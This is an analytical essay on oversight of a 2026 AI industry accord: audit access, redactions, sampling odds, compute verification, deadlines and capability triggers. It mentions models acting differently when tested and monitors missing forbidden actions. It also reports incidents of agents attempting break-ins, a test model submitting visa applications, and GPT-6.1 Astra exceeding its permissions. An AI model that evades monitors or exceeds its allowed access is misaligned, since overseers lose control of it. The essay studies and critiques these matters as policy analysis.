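A standard can also cover the conditions under which auditors work. Transluce will document its work at OpenAI under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. This will help readers compare how freely different evaluators worked, but AEF-1 does not set requirements for how good a developer's controls must be.

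The standard should also say how long a finding stays valid. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. They propose that a finding lapse when the facts it relied on no longer hold, and that a new release or serious incident prompt another review. Under the accord, a company could keep citing an audit of a monitoring system it had since replaced.

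### What the auditor can see

An auditor could examine four kinds of evidence. A model's outputs show what it does in a test, and its internals, the numerical activity that produces an answer, may help explain why. Training records show which behaviour the company rewarded. Employees may know about problems that were never written down.

METR's staff at Anthropic can use all these kinds of evidence to some extent, but they do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the design because the evaluators may also work for other developers, though it says it will generally try to share it when there is a strong enough reason.

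OpenAI will give Transluce access to at least one model that only the company uses. Transluce can also read raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It can request more access during its six weeks, though OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

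Conversations with employees have caused the most disagreement. Suppose an engineer knows that a colleague switched off an important alarm for a weekend. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. At OpenAI, an engineer not on the approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything of substance with the engineer. An engineer who fears for their job would probably say nothing.

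Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both views.

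Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other people who worked on safety, so he may not be impartial. But he knows the subject well, because he was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

### Who reads the report and what follows a bad finding

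Under the accord, the board committee can read the auditor's report without waiting for anyone to remove trade secrets. But the committee has no deadline for getting a problem fixed, and outsiders might never learn that it had done nothing.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, which differ in the right to publish. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval. Those at the two higher levels can publish without it, but Anthropic can remove certain kinds of confidential information. METR is at the highest level and can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

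Anthropic used this right extensively in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

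OpenAI's evaluators have tighter limits. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could include its most capable ones, but the safety committee will receive Transluce's full findings. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

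Outside evaluators can put pressure on a company mainly by publishing what they find. In May 2026, before the accord, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and did not think the company's report adequately supported its conclusion. One of METR's criticisms was that a staff survey Anthropic had cited used a small sample. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access five months later, which is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company and keep working with it. But METR could not make Anthropic change its conclusion or delay a model.

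### How much a sample can miss

An auditor cannot read everything, so what an audit finds depends partly on luck. Suppose a developer carried out 40 training runs in a year and broke its rules in one of them. An auditor who examines 10 runs at random has a 25% chance of picking that one. If the developer broke its rules in two runs, the chance of picking at least one of them is:

1 − (30/40 × 29/39) ≈ 44%

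The first fraction is the chance that one of the bad runs is among the 30 that the auditor leaves out. The second is the chance that the other bad run is then among the remaining 29. With four bad runs, the auditor would find at least one about 70% of the time. An audit of this size is therefore fairly good at detecting repeated breaches but would probably miss a single one. To have a 90% chance of finding a single breach, the auditor would have to examine 36 of the 40 runs.

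A clean result should therefore change an observer's mind only a little. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the developer broke its rules in one run or in none. After a clean audit of 10 runs, the probability of a breach is:

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%

Even these figures assume that the auditor recognises every breach in the records it checks. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of detecting a single breach falls from 25% to 12.5%. The chance falls to zero if the company picks the 10 runs itself and avoids the one with the breach, or leaves that run off the list.

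Tests of controls have a similar limit, since a monitor that misses 5% of forbidden actions would still catch all 50 planted ones about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). The auditor also learns little from this test about kinds of misbehaviour they did not think to plant. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a good test result is less reliable evidence than records of ordinary use.

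Auditors can do much better than chance if they know which records to open. An employee's tip or a cluster of unexplained alarms might lead them straight to the bad run. This is a strong argument for giving them access to staff and internal messages.

The number of auditors matters too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with the process, but he still preferred six evaluators to none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

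### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much to trust an audit's conclusion. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine its risks as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

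They recommend level 1, which they equate with the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible and would need new technology and new ways of organising audits.

METR's work at Anthropic probably comes close to level 2, because its staff have broad access and can study how the company makes decisions. Transluce's pilot looks closer to level 1, since it covers one set of tests over six weeks. The accord sets no minimum level, so a company could meet the accord's wording by having an auditor read its own documents and interview a few managers. Customers might not realise how much weaker such an audit was.

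Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could benefit from greater demand for audits. But the levels also make it easier to criticise those organisations' work, because an evaluator that claimed level 2 would have to show that it had that access.

### Who checks the auditors

Many professions deal with weak auditors through accreditation, in which a recognised body confirms an auditor's competence and can withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with different certificates for different kinds of work. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards.

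California's new process for validating AI auditors is a step in this direction. The 2025 draft of AB 1405, one of the laws behind it, proposed a state register where AI auditors would enrol and the public could report misconduct. Such a register could help customers spot an auditor with a history of complaints or no relevant experience, but it could not show that a particular audit was thorough.

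The accord's signatories could agree to use only validated auditors, at least for their work in California, which would be a small burden. Strict entry rules could leave too few auditors, though, because few organisations currently know how to test frontier models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to increase the number of auditors quickly without lowering their quality, which will be difficult while the best candidates can also work for developers.

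### The companies' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons not to show outsiders everything. A training method may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to discover, and a rival might be able to copy it from a few pages of notes. Criminals could use a detailed account of a model's weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also feared that embedded staff might take proprietary information to competitors, according to The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

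Attackers can target evaluators too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. But an organisation that works inside several developers could hold secrets from all of them, which would make it more attractive to thieves.

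Secrecy can serve safety. Anthropic said that it made its November redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A supporter of pacing has a reason to keep a research shortcut private if publishing it would help every rival move faster. But keeping it private also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which motive mattered more for a given redacted passage.

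Brundage and colleagues accept that companies should keep many details confidential, but argue that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. A developer could show its most valuable secrets to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Anthropic already uses a version of this arrangement, in which METR's embedded team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

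Some precautions would make an audit less useful. The companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the embedded teams, but staff would be less likely to speak openly in front of a company observer. For this reason, METR included private interviews in its proposed conditions for an assessment. A ban on evaluators working inside two developers at once would do less harm, although it would reduce the already small supply of evaluators and make it harder to compare companies.

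The sharpest dispute was over control of the published reports. In September Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. Ten days later Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's findings. The episode suggests that public attention can improve the terms, but a company can reverse improvements it makes voluntarily.

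Evaluators can limit the damage from redactions if they have the right to describe what is missing. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues go further and suggest giving some regulators the complete report. The accord doesn't give regulators that right, so they would need another legal power to see the reports.

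Lawsuits could reveal information that a company would never publish voluntarily, because American courts can order it to hand over documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. OpenAI has yet to answer that allegation at trial. Ideally, an auditor should learn about such incidents early enough for the company to prevent the next one.

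### Checking a promise to slow down

A pledge about the pace of development would need different checks, because a company with excellent controls could still train a forbidden model. Holland & Knight point out that developers could agree on checkpoints as well as limits on computing power or automated research. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer trained it further.

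Computing power is probably the easiest of these to check, since it depends on chips, buildings and electricity that a company cannot easily hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to examine how governments could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It treats the computing that a developer declares separately from the computing that it leaves out.

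For declared work, inspectors would check that the developer trained the model as it claims and that the model passes the required tests. They could rerun a small part of the training on a separate, secure computer to see whether they get the same result. To find undeclared work, they would first compare the total capacity of known data centres with everything the developer had declared. Then they would have to look for hidden data centres or large numbers of chips spread over many places.

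Comparing capacity with declared use is called compute accounting, and small errors in it can matter. Suppose a developer has 500,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, and inspectors cannot account for 5% of their work. That is the work of 25,000 chips, which, running continuously, could carry out 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, in about 46 days. If a pledge limited each model to that amount, inspectors could miss a run of the maximum size every seven weeks.

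Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to make cheating harder:

- Security features built into the chips could keep a protected record of what the chips do.
- Devices on the network could intercept data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure physical signs of activity, such as power use, and show whether the declared work adds up.
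- Whistleblower programmes could protect and reward employees who report a hidden run.
- Interviews with employees might bring out inconsistencies in a company's account.
- Intelligence agencies could look for hidden data centres and other evidence of cheating.

The methods that depend on people could offer some assurance soon. The technical methods would be easier to evade until researchers solve several problems, such as detecting code disguised as the declared work. Checks could also expose secrets or give the inspectors too much power, so Baker and colleagues favour limiting what the devices can record and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

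Their proposals have to work against a government determined to cheat, so a pledge among American companies might need less verification. Cloud providers keep records of the computing power developers rent, and Nvidia knows who bought many of the chips. Inspectors could compare those records with the developers' declarations without putting new devices in every data centre. But the records would cover Google less well than some other signatories, because it designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres.

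Even perfect compute accounting would not show how fast a company was advancing. A better training method can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations, and a limit on chips would not stop AI systems from discovering such methods. To check a limit on automated research, inspectors would have to measure how much of a company's progress came from its own models, which is hard. METR had deep access for its November assessment but still found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

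## When the promises fall due and what would trigger stronger ones

The accord had no deadlines when the executives signed it. The first came 65 days later, on 3 December 2026, when representatives of the six signatories agreed on a timetable at a meeting with members of the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that Trump had announced in October. The White House published the results in a statement on X, Folha de Pernambuco reported.

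### The deadlines of 3 December

The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA. By the same day, they are to announce a process for introducing their internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and their board committees should have met to review compliance with the accord.

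The last two items are due on the same date, but the promise on minimum standards is stronger. The White House says the signatories "committed" to those standards, while each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet". A company without standards on 1 February will have broken a commitment, but it could hold its first committee meeting in March and still say that it had aimed for January.

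Some news reports missed this distinction. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) lists the committee meetings among the things companies must do. A Chinese account of Semafor's reporting, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), describes the aim as a promise to set up the committees. The White House's wording is the better standard for judging the companies in February.

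Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That is fair, because a company with no auditor on 1 January can no longer say that it is still arranging one. But the companies agreed to announce only the process for introducing controls. A company could hire an auditor without naming it, and outsiders would have to take the company's word that the auditor existed.

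The order of the dates is also odd, because auditors may start work a month before the companies have minimum standards for the controls being audited. There is no date for a first audit, so a board committee that meets in January may have no audit report to read. There is also no common date by which the controls must work. Folha de Pernambuco describes the announcement due in December as a roadmap and timetable for introducing them, which suggests that each company will choose its own date.

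The controls must cover "critical areas", which nobody has fully defined, according to a Semafor observation relayed by 凤凰网. Folha de Pernambuco gives cybersecurity and biological security as examples, but neither it nor CNA mentions the chemical threats that the accord lists. A company could therefore publish its roadmap on time and leave chemical threats out.

The accord requires controls against models that access systems in "unintended" ways, but the White House now writes "unexpected", which is less strict. A developer that has seen its agent attempt break-ins in ten earlier tests may well expect another, although it does not intend one. The accord's older wording should still apply.

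The signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum gives the accord a permanent office and staff, and working through it could bring in Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign. But the forum depends on its members and has no authority over them. The signatories set no date for writing common audit standards.

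### The task force and its report

The task force has taken on part of the public supervision that the accord left out. Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

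This system could fill one of the accord's gaps, since the signatories did not promise to report incidents. The task force's leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But officials did not discuss new laws or rules at the task force's first formal meeting, so for now they would have to enforce the warning with powers their agencies already have.

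Trump gave the task force 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from his announcement on 4 October, or on 12 February if they run from the adoption of the charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) counts them in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

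On either count, the report comes within two weeks of the companies' last deadline. Its drafters could record which companies met the deadlines, but they will have little time to find out whether any of the controls work.

### One doubling between the signing and the last deadline

The accord's signatories have 124 days from the signing until 31 January. Whether that is a long time depends on how fast the models improve. Researchers often measure this improvement by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

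METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used data from different periods to estimate how quickly this length doubles. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated the doubling time for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gave an estimate. The last column of the table applies each estimate to the 124 days.

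| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length over 124 days |
|---|---|---|
| METR, data since 2024 | 89 days | 2.6 times |
| Anthropic | About 4 months | 2 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80% success | 4.2 months | 2 times |
| METR, data since 2019 | About 196 days | 1.6 times |

On the middle estimates, if an agent could handle a one-day task when the executives signed, its successor could handle a two-day task by the end of January. The successor could do more between human checks, so a control that was adequate in September may no longer be adequate.

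These figures are projections of earlier trends into that autumn and winter, not measurements. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit in the spring. A correction in March lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. Most of the tasks involve software and have a clear right answer, so a doubled value does not mean a model has become twice as dangerous.

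### Date triggers and capability triggers

All the December deadlines are date triggers, so the duties fall due on a fixed day regardless of what the models can do by then. A capability trigger would make a duty fall due when a model reaches a stated level of ability.

Dates are easy to check and leave a company little room to argue about their meaning. They work well for tasks a company should do anyway, such as hiring an auditor, but less well for precautions against a particular danger, because the danger may arrive a month before the date or three years after it.

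Shortly before the December meeting, for example, American AI companies made discoveries that affect the security of encryption in current use. Officials and companies repeated the government's view that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", CNA reported. That view may be right, but no pledge in the accord falls due when a model helps to weaken encryption, so officials had to decide what to do after the discovery. With a capability trigger, they could have settled the response beforehand, such as by requiring a developer to tell the government before giving such a model internet access.

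The weakness of a capability trigger is that somebody has to measure the ability, and measure it in time. Suppose a company thinks that a model becomes dangerous at tasks of 100 hours. It tests its models every 60 days and needs another 30 days to add safeguards, so up to 90 days can pass between a model's crossing of the line and the company's response. If task lengths double every 122 days, they grow in 90 days by a factor of:

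2^(90/122) ≈ 1.67

The company should therefore act when a test shows 60 hours, because 60 × 1.67 is about 100. If it tested only twice a year and needed the same 30 days, it would have to act at about 30 hours. The calculation assumes smooth growth, and a new model can jump well past its predecessor, so a cautious company would leave a wider margin.

Legislators often use the computing power spent on training as a proxy for a model's ability, as in the FRONTIER Act, because a developer knows the figure before training starts. But a compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. California's SB 53 deals with this by combining a threshold with a scheduled review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, a state department must recommend whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. The accord's signatories could do something similar with little effort by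 agreeing to review their standards every few months.

### How OpenAI's own threshold worked

OpenAI provides the best-documented recent example of a company setting its own capability trigger. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of hacking capability. A model is High if, for example, it could automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

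OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It declared the model Critical on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests to selected customers. It planned to limit the full abilities to a small group of testers.

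The threshold clearly had an effect, because OpenAI acted on a suspicion 25 days before it was sure, as it should under a capability trigger. But the company wrote the threshold, ran the tests, declared the result and decided that its safeguards were good enough. It could also change the threshold, and Axios had reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. Crossing the highest level led to restrictions on the product but did not keep it off the market.

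OpenAI did keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, but for a different reason. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Critical level measures a model's ability, not this kind of behaviour. A model with mediocre hacking skills that ignores its limits may be riskier to leave unattended than a highly skilled one that respects them, so a good trigger would have to test both ability and behaviour.

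### What a shared trigger would need

If six companies each set a private threshold, they can respond differently to the same danger. To set a shared trigger, they would have to agree on a test, a result that counts as crossing the threshold, and what a company must then do. They could agree, for example, that a developer may not connect an agent to the internet if the agent attacked a forbidden system in more than 1 in 1,000 simulated tasks. Someone outside the company would have to run or observe the test, because a developer about to launch a model has a reason to try less hard to bring out the model's worst behaviour.

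The federal government has part of such a system. Trump's order of 2 June provides for a classified process to assess the hacking abilities of AI models and decide which are "covered frontier models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. This trigger is the same for every developer, and companies cannot change it. But it covers only hacking, and because the process is classified, the public cannot tell how close a model is to the threshold.

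Crossing the threshold also has mild consequences. Under the order, companies may voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer can submit its model the day before release and still take part.

Two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, disagree about how strong the consequence should be when a model fails its tests. In June, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the model's release. In OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, the evaluator could not stop a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) compares the two proposals and says that most of what OpenAI's system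 would need does not exist yet and policymakers would have to build much of it.

A private agreement to halt would carry the same antitrust risk as a joint slowdown, so the companies would be legally safer if the government set the threshold for halting. In the meantime, they could adopt a common test, which would at least make their results comparable, and each company could decide for itself how to respond.

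### Training, internal use or release

The duty to monitor models "during training and deployment", as quoted by The Western Journal, doesn't specify whether deployment begins when a company's own engineers start using a model or when customers do. Suppose a developer finishes training a model, gives it to its engineers on 15 November and releases it on 1 March. If only release counts as deployment, the developer has no duty to monitor the model during the 106 days its engineers are using it before release, which is most of the doubling time on the four-month estimates.

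The broader reading makes more sense because an agent with access to a developer's own computers can do a lot of damage, and the summer's break-ins began in tests that no customer had requested. OpenAI's Critical level already applies during development, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. The federal testing in Trump's June order depends on a release date, so a company that used its strongest model only internally would never have to decide whether to take part.

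The published accounts of the December deadlines leave unclear whether the new teams and auditors must cover models already in training on 31 December. The companies could clarify this with one sentence in their roadmaps, and it is the first thing to look for there.

### The missing definition, and who would declare that superintelligence is near

Trump's September order allowed 60 days for proposing a definition of "Super Intelligence", a period that ended on 28 November. No proposal had become public by early December, though the president's science adviser may have delivered one privately. Crowell & Moring describe the task as drafting legislative language, so Congress would still need to turn any proposal into law.

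Trump returned to the subject on the day the period ended. He was angry that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial intelligence", and wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. The report mentions no definition of the term, and requiring people to use it would not settle what it means.

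The delay barely affects the current accord, because its duties apply to "frontier models". It would matter a great deal to a stronger pledge, such as a promise to halt at superintelligence. The term's present legal meaning is so broad that a spam filter could trigger the halt, but a halt triggered only by the kind of machine Bostrom described might come too late to be useful.

The accord also does not make anyone responsible for declaring that such a machine is close. The developer would know first, but it has reasons to exaggerate to investors and to play down the danger to regulators. An external auditor would be more neutral, but auditors assess only controls under the accord. The task force could ask the science advisers to make the judgement, if companies showed them unreleased models. Meta's chief AI officer warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, but this did not change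 Meta's duties under the accord.

A pledge could sensibly replace the word "superintelligence" with abilities that people can test, such as a model completing a month-long research project without help or copying itself to an outside server against instructions. Experts who disagree about what superintelligence is could still agree on whether a model had done one of these things.

### When "over time" becomes law

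The accord refers to legislation "over time" but sets no date or condition, so a company that signed it could still call a law premature in 2030 without contradicting it. The administration is in no hurry for a law either, and on the day of the signing Vice President Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

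Congress already has draft legislation on frontier AI. By 2 June, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) had a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with a section on frontier AI governance. They introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later.

Even after a bill passes, it takes time to apply. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A federal law passed in the summer of 2027 with the same delay would take effect in the summer of 2028. If the four-month doubling trend held, the length of task that models can complete would grow eightfold during that year. This is a good argument for writing capability triggers into a statute, since legislators cannot know which models will exist when it takes effect.

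### A ban until conditions are met

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, starts from the opposite assumption. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Its signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, but none of the executives who later signed the accord.

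The two texts differ most when nobody knows whether a model is safe. The accord allows work to continue while the auditors investigate, whereas the *Statement* keeps work on superintelligence banned until the doubt is resolved. The *Statement*'s conditions are also triggers, but meeting them permits development, while reaching a capability threshold restricts it.

Critics found the conditions too vague to use. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, objected that nobody could turn such a statement into policy. The statement does not specify what share of scientists makes a consensus or how to measure public support. Supporters can answer that a short public appeal is meant to set a direction, and that legislators routinely turn loose aims into precise rules. That defence is reasonable, but it leaves the hard part, writing those rules, still to be done.

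A deeper objection is that the first condition may be impossible to meet. Scientists might refuse to call superintelligence safe until they had studied something close to it, which the ban could prevent anyone from building. Drug regulators avoid a similar problem by allowing trials in stages, starting with small doses. A ban could similarly permit research up to a stated level, but someone would have to set that level, and the lack of a definition of superintelligence would again be a problem.

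Others worry about enforcement. A ban only in the United States could give the lead to China, and a worldwide ban would need inspection methods that researchers are still developing. Whoever enforced it would also gain great power over the technology and might be tempted to develop it in secret. If superintelligence could have cured diseases sooner, a long ban would also mean more deaths from them. Supporters consider this a smaller harm than the risk of losing control permanently, a judgment that depends largely on how likely they think that loss is.

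The accord avoids these difficulties because it forbids nothing that depends on superintelligence. The companies could make an intermediate pledge to stop once tests showed a specific ability, and to wait until an outside evaluator confirmed that their safeguards worked. This would keep the *Statement*'s burden of proof but avoid its undefined terms.

### What falls due next

The table lists the dates known in early December 2026.

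| Date | What falls due | Who has to act | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Internal team in place and external auditor hired | The six signatories | Agreed, no penalty |
| 31 December 2026 | Announcement of a process for introducing internal controls | The six signatories | Agreed, no penalty |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | The largest frontier developers | Law, with civil penalties |
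| 1 January 2027 | First recommendations on updating the definitions in SB 53 | California's Department of Technology | Law |
| 3 January 2027 | New Congress begins, and sponsors must reintroduce the FRONTIER Act | Members of Congress | Their choice |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for controls | The six signatories | "Committed", no penalty |
| 31 January 2027 | Board committees meet to review compliance | The six signatories | "Will aim" |
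| 1 or 12 February 2027 | Report on AI's risks and opportunities | Super Intelligence Force | Presidential instruction |
| No date | First external audit, common audit standards, a shared capability threshold | The six signatories | The accord promises an audit and meetings on standards, but no threshold |
| No date | A law based on the four layers | Congress and the President | "Over time" |
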